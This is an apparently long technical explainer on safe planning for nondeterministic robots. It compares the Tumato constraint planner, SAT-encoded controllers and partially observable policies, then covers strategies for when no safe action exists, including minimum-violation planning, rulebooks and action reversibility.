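The planner creates a separate CSP for each valid state, which it treats as the start of a plan. A five-step plan has six moments, numbered 0 to 5. Each moment has four state variables: location, battery, load and conveyor. For each of the eight actions, each step also has a true-or-false variable exec(a, t), which is true if the robot executes action a at step t. That makes 24 state variables and 40 action variables, or 64 in total.

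A step has no fixed duration. Vermaelen and Holvoet (2025) describe an action as continuing until one of its effects occurs or the robot stops it.

The constraints are of the following types:

- **Starting state.** The four variables at moment 0 have the values of the state in question.
- **Preconditions.** If exec(`receive_workpiece`, t) is true, the location at t is workstation 1 and the load is free.
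- **Effects.** If exec(`receive_workpiece`, t) is true, the conveyor is on and the robot is loaded at t + 1. Only the nominal effect counts here.
- **Unchanged variables.** The location at t + 1 equals the location at t unless the robot executes a move action at step t. The other three variables have similar constraints.
- **Resources.** Two actions that need the same resource cannot both be true at step t.
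- **Goal.** The active goal holds at some moment of the plan.

The constraints on unchanged variables are easy to forget because people take them for granted. Without them, the solver could reach the goal "battery ok" by executing `stop_conveyor` and giving the battery a new value. Logicians call the problem of specifying what an action leaves unchanged the frame problem. Tumato adds the missing constraints automatically, so the designer lists only what an action changes.

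The resource constraints rule out most combinations of actions. Seven of the factory robot's eight actions use the motors, and the eighth, `stop_conveyor`, uses only the conveyor. Of the 28 possible pairs, 23 are ruled out because they share a resource. The other five combine `stop_conveyor` with one of the four moves or with `charge`.

The goals have an order of priority, and the starting state determines which one is active. In 16 of the 32 states the battery is low, so the goal is to charge it. In eight states the battery is ok and the robot is loaded, so the goal is to unload. In the remaining eight, the goal is to pick up a workpiece.

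Some plans reach the goal in fewer than five steps, so the constraints must let the robot do nothing in the remaining steps. They should allow this only after the robot reaches the goal. Otherwise the solver could put an empty step at the start of the plan, which would give the policy an empty entry and make the robot wait forever.

When the solver finds a plan, Tumato keeps only its first step as the policy entry and moves on to the next state.

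### State rules and reaction rules

The original Tumato enforced safety through reaction rules, which force or forbid an action when a condition holds in the current state. To keep the belt off in the corridor and at the charger, Vermaelen and Holvoet need several:

- If the robot is in the corridor or at the charger and the belt is on, it must execute `stop_conveyor`.
- If the robot is in one of those places and the belt is off, it must not execute `receive_workpiece` or `deliver_workpiece`.
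- If the belt is on, the robot must not execute `move_to_corridor`, `move_to_charger` or `move_to_workstation_1`.

The last rule includes `move_to_workstation_1` because the robot may fail to leave the corridor. The designer has to study the action's possible outcomes to notice this. The list in the published specification ends with the comment "And probably more rules".

The 2023 extension replaces the list with one state rule, "in the corridor or at the charger, the conveyor is off". For each possible outcome of each action, the planner turns this rule into a constraint that if the robot executes the action, the state after that outcome must satisfy the rule. The factory robot's eight actions have 12 outcomes in total, so one state rule produces 12 constraints per step, or 60 for a five-step plan.

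Most of these constraints have no effect. For example, `deliver_workpiece` leaves the robot at workstation 2, where the belt may run. Only four of the 12 can rule anything out:

| Action | Outcome | What the constraint requires before the action |
|---|---|---|
| `move_to_corridor` | in corridor | conveyor off |
| `move_to_charger` | at charger | conveyor off |
| `move_to_workstation_1` | still in corridor | conveyor off |
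| `charge` | still at charger, battery ok | conveyor off |

The first three rows are the prohibitions the designer would otherwise write by hand. The fourth is missing from the published reaction rules, which require a robot at the charger with its belt running to stop the belt, but allow it to start charging at the same time. The state rule forbids this because the belt would still be on if charging took effect first. The gap is minor, since the robot is already in a fail state and stopping the belt takes very little time, but it supports Vermaelen and Holvoet's point that a state rule may cover situations the designer did not think of.

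A state rule can also force an action. If the robot is in the corridor with the belt on and does nothing, the next state is the same and violates the rule. The solver therefore has to choose an action that ends this situation, so the first reaction rule is unnecessary too.

The difference grows when the model changes. Suppose an engineer adds an action `test_conveyor` that switches the belt on and has no precondition. With reaction rules, someone must remember to forbid the action in the corridor and at the charger, whereas the planner derives both prohibitions from the state rule and the action's effect.

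Vermaelen and Holvoet write that the new approach needs an order of magnitude fewer rules. In their example, one rule replaces six requirements on individual actions. A larger reduction is plausible in a factory with more locations and actions, but Vermaelen and Holvoet do not report a rule count for one.

Reaction rules are still useful when a requirement concerns an action itself. An example from the 2025 paper is the requirement that a robot brake when it detects an obstacle.

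The solver checks alternative effects at every step of the plan, but it does not plan what to do after them. For example, if `receive_workpiece` jams the belt, the resulting state has its own CSP and policy entry. Handling these states separately keeps each CSP small. With three outcomes per step, a plan that branched on every outcome would have 3⁵ = 243 endings after five steps.

### Three policy entries

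In one state, the robot is in the corridor with the battery ok, no load and the belt off. The active goal is to be loaded, and only `receive_workpiece` has that nominal effect. Its precondition requires the robot to be at workstation 1, and only `move_to_workstation_1` takes it there, so the shortest plan is to move and then receive. Both possible outcomes of the move leave the belt off, so the state rule permits it, and the policy entry for this state is `move_to_workstation_1`.

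If the battery is low and everything else is the same, the goal of charging takes priority. Only `charge` makes the battery ok, and the robot must be at the charger to execute it. The plan is therefore to move to the charger and then charge, so the entry for this state is `move_to_charger`. The two states have the same preconditions and safety constraints on the first step and differ only in the goal constraint.

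In the next example, the robot is at workstation 2 with the battery ok, no load and the belt on, and the goal is again to be loaded. Vermaelen and Holvoet note that without the state rule, the planner would send the robot towards workstation 1 with the belt still on, since the belt has to run there anyway. With the rule, the constraint on `move_to_corridor` requires the belt to be off, so the entry for this state is `stop_conveyor`.

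### Actions that run at the same time

The resource constraints alone would let the robot run `stop_conveyor` and `move_to_corridor` together. The planner still forbids this, because either action may take effect first and the planner checks each action's outcomes separately. The specified durations suggest that the belt would stop in time, since stopping takes 1 unit and the move takes 2, but the planner does not use them to work out which action takes effect first.

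A proof that relied on the order would be only as reliable as the timing estimates. Ignoring those estimates wastes little time here. If the durations are accurate, a full cycle of one pickup and one delivery takes 32 units, and stopping the belt during the two departures would save 2 units, about 6 per cent.

The method also reduces the number of checks. If an action with three outcomes runs at the same time as one with two, the planner checks five possible next states instead of the six needed to cover every combination. The difference grows quickly with more actions.

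However, the method assumes that the robot can reconsider after the first effect. Suppose a two-armed robot tips over if it extends both arms, and a state rule forbids having both extended. Extending either arm alone leads to a permitted state, so the planner could select both actions at once. The robot would be safe if one arm finished first and it then stopped the other, but it would fall if both arms reached full extension at nearly the same moment. In the 2025 paper, Vermaelen and Holvoet advise designers to assign a shared resource to actions that interfere with each other, which prevents them from running together. In this case, the state rule is not enough unless the designer also recognizes the interference.

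### Run times and growth

Vermaelen and Holvoet measured the planner on a 1.6 GHz dual-core processor. Tumato adds constraints during planning to keep the plans for different states free of conflicts.

| Model | Valid states | Actions | Time | Constraints, start to peak | Variables, start to peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot | 32 | 8 | 2 to 3 seconds | 518 to 5,266 | 823 to 8,487 |
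| Larger model | 2,688 | 18 | about 75 seconds | 1,130 to 5,545 | 1,787 to 8,911 |

The first CSP for the factory robot has 823 variables, far more than the 64 counted above. Much of the difference probably comes from auxiliary variables, such as those for the possible next states and the truth of individual conditions. Memory use was negligible in both cases. The state rule produced slightly larger CSPs than an approach based on reaction rules, but their sizes were of the same order of magnitude.

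The larger model has 84 times as many states and took 25 to 38 times as long. Time per state fell from roughly 80 milliseconds to 28, perhaps because program startup takes up much of the smaller model's three-second run. The peak number of constraints hardly differed between the models. Vermaelen and Holvoet do not explain why, and two measurements are too few to establish a trend.

The number of CSPs is a firmer basis for predictions. Tumato solves one for every valid state, and each additional two-valued variable doubles the number of states unless the designer excludes some. Adding ten such variables to the larger model would raise the time from 75 seconds to about 21 hours, even if each CSP took no longer than before. That may still be acceptable for a policy that the planner computes once, but adding twenty variables instead of ten would raise the time to about two and a half years.

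The backward propagation described earlier could determine which states are safe almost at once for 48,384 state-action pairs. The constraint solver does more work because it also finds sets of actions that can run together and plans for reaching the goals. It lets the designer state different kinds of requirements without writing a new algorithm for each.

Vermaelen and Holvoet call the extended planner Tumato 2.0, the name they used in a 2024 article in *Annals of Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. In the language described in the 2025 paper, alternative effects and durations are optional, and goals may be conditional or unconditional. Designers can also combine several goals that the robot must achieve at the same time, which can require longer plans. If the factory robot had to be both charged and empty, it would need seven steps when starting at workstation 1 with a low battery,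 a load and a running belt. The specification would therefore be unrealizable under the current limit of five steps.

Tumato 2.0 does not read PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, and Vermaelen and Holvoet say that it does not apply directly to arbitrary FOND problems. Its speed is therefore hard to compare with that of planners tested on shared benchmarks.

### Two other encodings

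Geffner and Geffner also translate planning into constraints, but they solve for a whole policy at once. In 2010, Pralet, Verfaillie and colleagues, in *Constraint-Based Controller Synthesis in Non-Deterministic and Partially Observable Domains*, used constraints to find policies for robots that cannot observe their full state. The three approaches differ as follows:

| | Tumato | Geffner and Geffner | Pralet and colleagues |
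|---|---|---|---|
| Solves for | a plan from each valid state | a controller for one starting state | a table from observations and memory to actions |
| Endless retries on the way to a goal | allowed under fairness | allowed under fairness, or excluded on request | excluded |
| Forbidden states | every outcome checked | not built in | every reachable state checked |
| Growth | one CSP per valid state | formula grows with the square of the controller's size | possible tables grow exponentially with the number of observations |

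### A whole policy as one formula

Geffner and Geffner write the problem as a logical formula whose variables are either true or false. A SAT solver then looks for values that make the whole formula true. ("SAT" is short for satisfiability. A SAT problem is a CSP in which every variable has two values.)

The formula describes a controller with k nodes, including a start node and a goal node. Each node has at most one action, and each possible outcome of that action leads to a next node. The variables record which facts the controller relies on at a node, which action it executes there, and where each outcome leads. Further variables record which nodes the controller can reach from the start and which can reach the goal within a given number of steps. The clauses of the formula require, among other things, that

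- the preconditions of a node's action hold at that node,
- a fact that was false before an action and that the action does not make true stays false,
- every node that the controller can reach from the start can itself reach the goal.

The solver starts with k = 2 and adds one node at a time until the formula has a solution.

In the gripper example, the arm has to get a part from the table into the box. The solver needs at least three nodes, because no single action is certain to put the part in the box and none can be retried until it does. It can use one node for "on the table", one for "in the gripper" and one for the goal. At the first node the arm executes `lift`, which leads to the second node or back to the first. At the second it executes `carry_low`, which leads to the goal or back to the first. The goal can be reached from both nodes, so this is a solution.

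The formula excludes `carry_high` without a special rule for the floor. If the part falls to the floor, it is no longer on the table, in the gripper or on the rim, so no action's precondition holds at the next node. That node cannot reach the goal, which violates the last requirement.

To obtain strong policies instead, Geffner and Geffner change one line. A node now counts as one step further from the goal only if *all* its possible next nodes are closer, whereas before, one was enough. The node for `lift` fails this test because it is one of its own successors, while `slide` followed by `push` passes. (The changed line also needs a clause that gives every reachable node short of the goal an action. Otherwise a dead end passes the test, because it has no successors that could fail it.)

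The controller can be much smaller than the set of states it handles. Geffner and Geffner prove this using the example of a car on a road with a spare tyre at every stop. Each drive may cause a flat tyre, which uses up a spare. By the end, the car may have left behind any combination of used and unused spares, so the number of reachable states grows exponentially with the length of the road. But spares behind the car no longer matter, so a road with m sections needs only 2m nodes. For 20 sections, 40 nodes cover more than half a million states, each of which would need its own entry in a table like Tumato's.

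The formula grows polynomially with the numbers of facts and actions. Earlier SAT encodings for this type of planning had one variable for each state, so they grew exponentially. The drawback of the new encoding is that the number of variables grows with the square of the number of nodes.

Geffner and Geffner compared their SAT planner with PRP and two others, allowing one hour per problem. Their planner had trouble with controllers of more than 30 nodes, especially on large problems. It solved none of a set of 20 large tyre problems, while PRP solved them all. It did much better where many short plans reach the goal only with luck. In one such domain, an agent digs for items at sites that are either close or safe. The SAT planner solved all 51 problems, while PRP solved about a quarter of the smaller ones and 6 per cent of the larger ones. Geffner and Geffner designed that domain to have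 many misleading plans, and the timings date from 2018, so the comparison is better evidence about which problems suit each method than about which planner is faster today.

The encoding has no fail states, but a designer could add a safety rule as an extra clause. The clause must require facts to be true, not false. A fact that is true at a node always holds when the controller is there, but a fact that is false at a node may also hold, because the formula leaves out facts that the controller does not rely on. A clause that only required "belt on" to be false in the corridor could therefore be satisfied while the belt was running. The clause should instead require at least one of three facts to be true at every reachable node: the robot is at workstation 1, the robot is at workstation 2, or the belt is off.

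To use the result, the robot has to keep track of its current node and move to the next one according to the outcome it observes. If someone carries the robot to another place, the recorded node no longer matches its situation. A robot with a Tumato policy would instead look up its new state and continue from there.

### Policies for robots that cannot see everything

Tumato and the SAT encoding both assume that the robot can tell which outcome has occurred. Pralet and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, only some state variables are observable, and a policy maps what the robot observes to an action. Constraints describe the possible starting states, the possible transitions, and the actions feasible in each state.

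Their example is a robot on a grid with three columns and two rows. The robot starts in one of the two middle cells and can detect only the walls around it. A wall separates the middle cells, so the robot detects walls to the north and south in both. Its goal is to stop in the upper middle cell. No policy based on current observations alone can do this, because the robot would have to stop in the upper middle cell but keep moving in the lower one, where it detects the same walls.

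The robot can solve the problem by remembering a single value. It first moves east. If it is now in the lower right corner, it moves north. From the upper right corner, it moves west and changes its memory from 1 to 2. When it next detects walls to the north and south with its memory at 2, it must be in the upper middle cell, so it stops. If the lower right corner is forbidden, the robot can use the same method but go through the left-hand column.

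To include memory, Pralet and colleagues add a variable with N possible values to the state and let the controller set it at each step. The search method does not have to change, but the number of possible policies increases. The grid has five distinct observations, and without memory the robot can respond to each with one of four moves or by stopping, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 policies. With two memory values, there are ten combinations of observation and memory and nine possible responses to each, which gives about 3.5 billion policies. Excluding moves into walls lowers both numbers.

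Their algorithm, Simulate and Branch, avoids listing all these policies. It starts with an empty policy and simulates every possible run. When a run produces an observation the policy does not cover, the algorithm chooses an action and continues. If a run enters a forbidden state or can no longer succeed, the algorithm goes back to a choice that contributed to the failure and tries another. CIRCA's planner worked similarly. Pralet and colleagues state that the algorithm is sound and complete, but omit the proofs for lack of space. Completeness holds for the chosen number of memory values, so a failure with N = 2 does not exclude a solution with N = 3.

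The algorithm can search for policies that reach a goal, stay safe forever, or do both. For safety alone, every run must go on forever without entering a forbidden state. For goals, every run must end in a goal state, and the algorithm rejects any policy that could loop. It makes no fairness assumption, so its fully observable counterpart is strong planning. For the factory robot, it would find a policy that obeys the belt rule but none that guarantees a workpiece, because `receive_workpiece` could fail every time.

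The factory robot also shows how memory could replace a sensor. Suppose it can no longer observe whether its belt is on, but it starts in the corridor with the belt off. After a failed pickup, it cannot tell whether the belt is running or jammed, but it can try again in either case. After a successful pickup, the belt is certainly on. The robot stops it, sets its memory to 2, and drives off only when the memory is 2. It resets the memory when it leaves the corridor and does the same after a delivery. While its battery lasts, it can shuttle between the workstations without breaking the belt rule. Without memory, it could not determine when to leave because it could not distinguish "loaded, belt running" from "loaded, belt stopped".

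Pralet and colleagues compared their program, Dyncode, with a planner by Bonet, Palacios and Geffner that also produces controllers with limited memory. On one 4 × 4 grid problem, Dyncode took 0.26 seconds and the other planner took 5,730 seconds. Dyncode took another 2.35 seconds to prove that no controller with less memory would work. The comparison somewhat favours Dyncode, because Pralet and colleagues gave it the smallest sufficient amount of memory and some extra preconditions, such as not moving into walls. They also took the other planner's times from its published results, which were measured on a slightly slower processor. These advantages seem too small to explain a factor of 20,000, but on several easier problems the two programs were about equally fast.

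MBP, the planner by Cimatti and colleagues, can also plan with incomplete observations. It stores the sets of states the robot might be in as binary decision diagrams. MBP was clearly faster than Dyncode, because Dyncode examines every reachable state individually. But Dyncode's controllers were much smaller, and in one domain their size did not depend on the size of the room. For a robot with little on-board memory, the longer computation may be worth it, since it takes place only once, before the robot moves.

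## When no safe action exists

A planner that accepts only safe actions may run out of them in three situations. Before deployment, it may find a state with no safe action. During operation, an outside force may put the robot in a fail state, for instance when somebody switches on the factory robot's belt by hand while the robot is in the corridor. The robot may also be in a state that breaks no rule yet but from which no policy can guarantee safety, like the truck going too fast to stop before the end of its line. The designer still has time to change something in the first situation, but in the other two the robot has to do the best it can.

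### When the planner returns no policy

If the constraint problem for even one valid state has no solution, Tumato returns no policy and reports the state. This shows where planning failed, but often not why. On the 5 × 5 grid, 16 of the 25 cells (the four inner corners and 12 of the border cells) have no action that passes the one-step test. Reporting one of these cells does not show that the whole grid is unsafe. Backward propagation would show this, because it computes the entire unsafe region.

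The designer can respond by adding an action. This never makes a safe state unsafe, since every earlier policy is still available. If the agent on the grid can wait, all nine inner cells become safe, but the agent still cannot safely leave an inner corner. If the specification contained the goal, Tumato would return nothing, because no permitted plan reaches the goal from those corners. The designer would have to give up the goal in those cells or find another remedy.

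Changing the hardware can achieve more. Suppose new wheels stop the agent from drifting when it moves left or right, but not when it moves up or down. All nine inner cells are then safe, because each has a sideways move to another inner cell. The agent can also reach the goal in the middle of the right inner edge. From a corner, it takes at most four moves to go sideways to the middle column, up or down into the middle row, and then right to the goal. The proof now depends on the claim that the agent never drifts when it moves left or right. An engineer who deleted the two drift outcomes from the file without changing the wheels would get the same policy and the same proof, so the claim needs evidence from the real robot.

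Weakening the rule also enlarges the set of safe states, sometimes substantially. If the middle cell of the right-hand border is harmless and the designer permits it, eight cells become safe: that cell and every inner cell except the two left-hand corners. Under fairness, the agent can reach its goal from all eight. The proof is as strict as before, but the guarantee no longer covers the newly permitted cell.

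Excluding the state by assumption is the easiest remedy, but it is the only one that does not reduce the danger. The planner no longer reports a problem, yet the robot still has no safe action in that state. If the robot can still get there, the proof has the gap described earlier.

Researchers have tried to automate such repairs. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) mentions methods that locate the conflicting parts of a specification, find a similar specification that the robot can satisfy, or repair the model. A program can compute the smallest change, but somebody who knows the site has to judge whether a border cell is harmless.

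### Is it safe to stop?

Waiting is the most common action to add, and it suits a cart better than a drone. A cart on a level floor stays where it is even when its battery runs out, whereas a drone uses energy to hover, so its state gets worse the longer it waits.

Suppose a drone is d cells away from its only landing pad and has b units of charge. Flying one cell, hovering for one step and landing each use one unit, and being in the air with no charge is a fail state. The drone needs d units to reach the pad and one to land, so its state is safe exactly when b ≥ d + 1. Three cells away with ten units, it can hover for six steps before it must leave for the pad. If a gust may also hold the drone in place while it tries to fly, no state away from the pad is safe, because every attempt could fail until the battery was empty. Adding a wait action would not help. The designer would have to provide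 more landing places or show that gusts are limited.

The environment can also make waiting dangerous. *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events* (Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát, 2020) uses a test domain called Perestroika, named after a computer game, in which an agent crosses a grid of platforms. Some platforms are solid, while others shrink from large to medium to small and then disappear, killing any agent still on them. The agent can wait indefinitely on a solid platform but must leave a shrinking one before it disappears.

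Even for a cart, "stop" may be ambiguous. The factory robot uses its motors to hold itself in place while it transfers a workpiece, so cutting the power could let it move away from the workstation. Stopping its wheels in the corridor does not stop its belt. Pressing the robot's emergency stop button is safe only if the designer has worked out what every part of the machine does next.

### Getting back to safety

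Even when the robot is in a fail state, Tumato requires the next state to satisfy the rules. If several actions achieve this, the planner picks the one with the shortest duration or lowest cost.

Vermaelen and Holvoet give an example in which the factory robot is in the corridor, empty, with a low battery and the belt on. The policy selects `stop_conveyor`, which takes one unit of time. They write that `move_to_charger` would also restore safety, but this contradicts their rule that the belt must be off when the robot is at the charger. The alternative that satisfies the rule is `move_to_workstation_2`, where the belt may run, but it takes ten units, so the planner still chooses `stop_conveyor`.

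The durations matter because the state rule applies only to the state after the action. The robot would carry a running belt through the corridor for ten time units on its way to workstation 2, and the one-step test would not rule this out. An action without a stated duration is treated as taking zero time, so if the designer had left out all durations, the two actions would tie and the planner could choose the drive. Speed is also just a rough measure of danger. Vermaelen and Holvoet suggest that a designer could use costs or model risk explicitly instead.

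One-step recovery fails when the recovery action is unreliable. Suppose `stop_conveyor` had the alternative effect that the belt keeps running. In the corridor, the action would no longer pass the test, because the next state might still be a fail state, so the planner would have to send the robot to workstation 2 with its belt on. At the charger, every available action could leave the robot in a fail state, so Tumato would return no policy at all. In both places, the sensible response is to try to stop the belt again.

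A planner could allow longer recoveries by treating the safe states as a goal. It would first find the fail states with an action whose outcomes are all safe, then those with an action whose outcomes are all either safe or already found, and so on. The round in which a state is added is the largest number of steps that recovery from it can take. In the row of six cells described earlier, cell 2 is added in the first round and cell 1 in the second. With the unreliable belt, the corridor is added in the first round and the charger in the second, because the robot can drive from the charger through the corridor to workstation 2. This recovery is certain to succeed in the model, but the robot carries a running belt through the corridor. The robot could instead stay where it is and keep trying to stop the belt. This may work much sooner, but only fairness guarantees that it ever works, and fairness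 doesn't limit how long the robot remains in a fail state.

In 2023, Vermaelen and Holvoet left recovery over several steps to future research, along with weights that would let the solver treat some rules as more serious than others. Their 2025 paper still lists both as future work. In it, they describe multi-step recovery as temporarily allowing less safe states before safety is fully restored, and warn that this trade-off needs careful examination.

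### When it is too late to guarantee safety

In an inner corner of the 5 × 5 grid, all four moves fail the one-step test, but two are better than the others. From the top left inner corner, `move_right` and `move_down` each have one outcome on the border and two inside it, while all three outcomes of `move_up` and `move_left` are on the border. The truck one cell from the end of its line can no longer stop in time, but if it brakes from speed 3 to speed 2, it reaches the end with less than half the kinetic energy.

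The value function V is 1 for all these actions, so the robot cannot use it to choose between them. Tumato has no entry for a state with no safe action. A robot that reaches such a state anyway needs a way to compare violations.

### Refuse, or choose the least violation?

Vermaelen and Holvoet contrast their approach, Tumato, with the minimum-violation planning of Tůmová and colleagues. Tumato generates no behaviour unless it can guarantee safety, while minimum-violation planning looks for the behaviour that breaks the least important rules.

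Tůmová and colleagues give the example of a car that comes up behind a parked car. It should avoid collisions, stay in its lane and reach its destination. It cannot do all three, so a planner that insists on every rule finds nothing. Their method assigns a reward to each LTL formula φ and looks for an infinite run τ with the highest total,

Rew(τ) = sum of rew(φ) over all formulas φ that τ satisfies.

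If the rewards are 10 for avoiding collisions, 5 for arriving and 3 for staying in the lane, waiting behind the parked car forever earns 13 and ramming it earns at most 8. Overtaking it earns 15, so the car overtakes. Trying every subset of n formulas would mean solving up to 2^n separate planning problems, or 1,024 for ten formulas, but the algorithm needs only one search.

The scoring has two weaknesses. First, four minor rules worth 3 each outweigh a collision rule worth 10, so the numbers need careful tuning. Second, a run either satisfies a formula or does not, so once the car has left its lane, it has lost the lane reward for good, and the score does not reward it for returning.

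Another assumption is that every action has exactly one result. If actions could have several outcomes, a planner would have to compare policies by either their worst run or their average run. Tůmová and colleagues mention earlier work that avoids this choice by ranking the rules by importance and finding the longest initial part of the list that the robot can satisfy whatever the disturbances. This keeps a guarantee for the most important rules. But if the third rule is impossible, the guarantee covers only the first two, even if the robot could satisfy the fourth.

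Rulebooks rank rules instead of adding up rewards. The idea appeared in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), and Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli developed it further in a journal article in February 2026. According to Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, a rulebook specifies which rules come first, which are tied, and which have no defined order between them. The planner then finds all the actions optimal under this ranking.

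If the robot either keeps or breaks each rule, weights can express that safety comes first. Weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on reproduce a strict ranking because each exceeds the sum of those below it. Wongpiromsarn argues that no single weight can express this priority, but her argument holds only for violations that vary in size. If the score counts minutes of delay, for example, a long enough delay will outweigh any fixed penalty for a collision.

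Different people can also set different parts of a ranking. In Slutsky's example, a law could put avoiding harm to people or property first but let each manufacturer decide whether staying in the lane matters more than keeping away from the kerb. After an accident, investigators could check whether the vehicle followed the published ranking, which is harder when one number combines all the goals.

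The strongest case for rulebooks over refusal is a pedestrian who suddenly steps in front of a self-driving car. The car can brake and perhaps hit the pedestrian, or swerve and perhaps hit an oncoming car. Wongpiromsarn points out that a planner with a hard rule against harm can only declare the problem unsolvable, although the vehicle must still act. The example is also difficult for rulebooks, because both choices may violate the top rule. The planner then can't use the ranking to choose between them until somebody specifies how to measure the harm and compare uncertain outcomes. Wongpiromsarn reports that the team's algorithms did better than standard methods where those methods break down, but the university's announcement gives no figures.

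Refusing to return a policy makes most sense before deployment. A planner that always returned its least bad policy would return one for the 5 × 5 grid too, and the designer might not notice that the agent will eventually end up on the stairs. If the planner refuses, the designer has to deal with the problem while it is still easy to fix.

Refusing to act also prevents a planner from accepting safety violations in order to achieve its goal. *Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2019) considers systems that do make this trade, because an adversary makes it impossible to achieve a recurring task while keeping a safety rule. Its method first finds the policies with the highest probability of achieving the task, then picks from those the one with the fewest expected safety violations per cycle of the task. It would therefore select a policy that keeps the robot working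 and hits obstacles as rarely as possible over one that avoids every violation by stopping. This may be acceptable for brief entries into a restricted zone, but it is a poor rule for collisions with people.

A designer can combine the two approaches. Suppose a policy has safe actions in every safe state, and the designer adds least-violation actions in the unsafe ones. The proof for the safe states still holds, because a run that starts in a safe state never reaches an unsafe one unless something happens outside the model. The planner must not use a least-violation action where a safe one exists, and the designer must not count the added actions as part of the guarantee.

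*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses two planners in sequence. A nominal planner first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule. If none exists, perhaps because another driver has broken a rule or the specification is too strict, a second planner looks for the trajectory with the least violation. An operator or an automated verification system should then approve the manoeuvre. The rules are written in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measurements that change over time, which can score how well a trajectory satisfies each rule. The method requires that any trajectory scoring zero or more satisfies the rule. A trajectory with a negative score may also satisfy it, so the planner may reject a permitted trajectory but never accepts a violation as compliant.

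### Crossing danger between safe states

Chrpa and colleagues accept that a robot may have to pass through danger, but limit how long it stays there. They call a state safe if the robot can wait there without any sequence of outside events leading to a dead end. An underwater vehicle in a shipping lane is therefore in an unsafe state because a ship might come, even if the vehicle has plenty of time to leave. Under the definition used so far, that state could be safe, since a policy of leaving in time avoids the collision.

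Their actions have only one result each, and the uncertainty comes from events. After each action, any set of events that do not interfere with one another may occur. An action is unsafe in their terms if it may end in an unsafe state. The method works as follows:

1. Look for a robust plan, which no event can disrupt. If there is one, execute it.
2. Otherwise, look for an ordinary plan with at most d unsafe actions in a row, starting with d = 1 and raising d until a plan exists or d reaches a preset maximum.
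3. Execute the longest initial part of this plan that no event can disrupt and that ends in a safe state.
4. If there is no such part, look for a robust plan to the next safe state, or wait one step if that fails too. Then observe the state and return to step 3.

An existing planner can enforce the limit in step 2 with a counter that starts at d. Each unsafe action lowers the counter by one, and a safe action resets it to d. When the counter is at zero, the planner cannot choose another unsafe action.

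In one test problem, an underwater vehicle has to cross a ship's path twice. At the first crossing, the vehicle goes ahead because it needs only five steps to get across, while the ship needs eight to get in the way. At the second, the ship could arrive in time to block it, so the vehicle stops in a safe state, observes where the ship is, and finds a robust plan that passes behind it. This plan works because the ship only moves forwards.

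Chrpa and colleagues ran four methods 100 times on each of 12 simulated problems, six with the underwater vehicle and six with the platforms. Two ignore events when planning. One of these replans when the next action is impossible, and the other replans whenever an event occurs. The third is their earlier method, which estimates how close a state is to a dead end and heads for the nearest safe state when the danger is too great.

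| Method | Underwater vehicle: successes in 600 runs | Platforms: successes in 600 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Replan when the next action is impossible | 441 | 79 |
| Replan after every event | 413 | 47 |
| Estimate the danger | 573 | 563 |
| Limit consecutive unsafe actions | 600 | 600 |

The new method was also faster than the danger estimate on the platforms. On one 9 × 9 grid, it spent about 2 seconds planning and needed 58 actions on average, compared with 21 seconds and 153 actions for the danger estimate. It was slower on two of the underwater problems because it found no initial plan until d reached 3. The planner PRP, which looked for a complete strong cyclic policy, solved the first underwater problem in 987 seconds and none of the others within half an hour.

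These results depend on safe states being close together. If the agent has to cross three shrinking platforms in a row, no robust plan exists, because the last platform may disappear just as the agent gets there. A strong cyclic policy can still succeed. The agent steps onto the first platform and waits there until the other two are large enough to cross, stepping back only if the first platform shrinks to its small size. The method of Chrpa and colleagues never finds this solution, so the agent waits forever on solid ground. They consider this failure useful because the agent survives. Experts also have to tell the planner which states are safe, and a mistake would undermine the guarantee.

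Chrpa and Karpas later dropped the timing assumption and allowed any number of events between two actions, because real actions and events take different amounts of time. Comparing eight steps with five is then useless, because the ship might make all eight moves while the vehicle makes one. Their 2024 method does not limit consecutive unsafe actions and accepts only fully robust plans. They tested it on 18 problems designed to have such plans. An ordinary planner that ignored events happened to produce a robust plan for eight of them. Their method found one for all 18, but the two hardest took about 14 minutes each.

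### Can the robot undo an action?

A robot that cannot rule out a bad outcome may still prefer actions it can undo. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) examines the cost of undoing an action. It builds on Med and colleagues (2024), who call an action weakly reversible if, after each possible outcome, some run leads back to the original state, and strongly reversible if a policy guarantees the return under fairness.

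Canonaco and colleagues add a budget to each notion. The weak budget is the lowest possible cost of returning from the worst outcome. The strong budget is the highest cost the return policy could incur. If that policy contains a loop, the strong budget has no limit, because the robot might repeat the loop any number of times before it succeeds.

The factory robot shows the difference if we use durations as costs. When it executes `move_to_workstation_1`, it either arrives and can return to the corridor in 2 units, or stays in the corridor and has nothing to undo, so the strong budget is 2. Undoing `move_to_corridor` from workstation 1 is harder because the workstation may be blocked when the robot tries to return. The weak budget is 10, but the strong budget is unlimited.

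Undoing an action means restoring every variable to its original value, so some harmless actions are irreversible. If the battery is low, `charge` cannot be undone, because no action in the model drains the battery. A more general obstacle arises when an action changes a variable that its precondition does not mention. `charge` gives the same result whether the battery was low or ok before, so no single policy can return the robot to both starting states.

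Reversibility does not imply safety either. If the robot leaves workstation 2 with its belt running, it can drive back at a cost of 10, but it has already broken the belt rule, and driving back does not help anyone who has been hit by a falling workpiece. A reversal budget is therefore useful for choosing among actions that pass the safety test, or among violations whose harm is itself reversible.

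Canonaco and colleagues examined 1,871 actions from standard FOND test problems and found a weak reversal for 900 of them. For 383 of these, they also found a strong reversal that takes a limited number of actions, usually one. For another 506, the only strong reversals they found had no limit on the number of actions, and 504 of those 506 came from a single test domain. They proved 158 actions irreversible and could not classify 813. Their search considered only variables in the action's own precondition, so some of the 506 may have a strong reversal with such a limit that it missed.

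One proposal is that a machine should ask a human before it takes an action without an acceptable strong budget. For example, a program that shops online may put an item in the basket on its own, because removing it takes one step, but should ask before it places an order that it might have to return. The rule is easiest to apply to robots that can wait for an answer, such as a cart at its charger. A drone with little charge left may have to act before the answer arrives.

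## Checking the actions of planners that carry no guarantee

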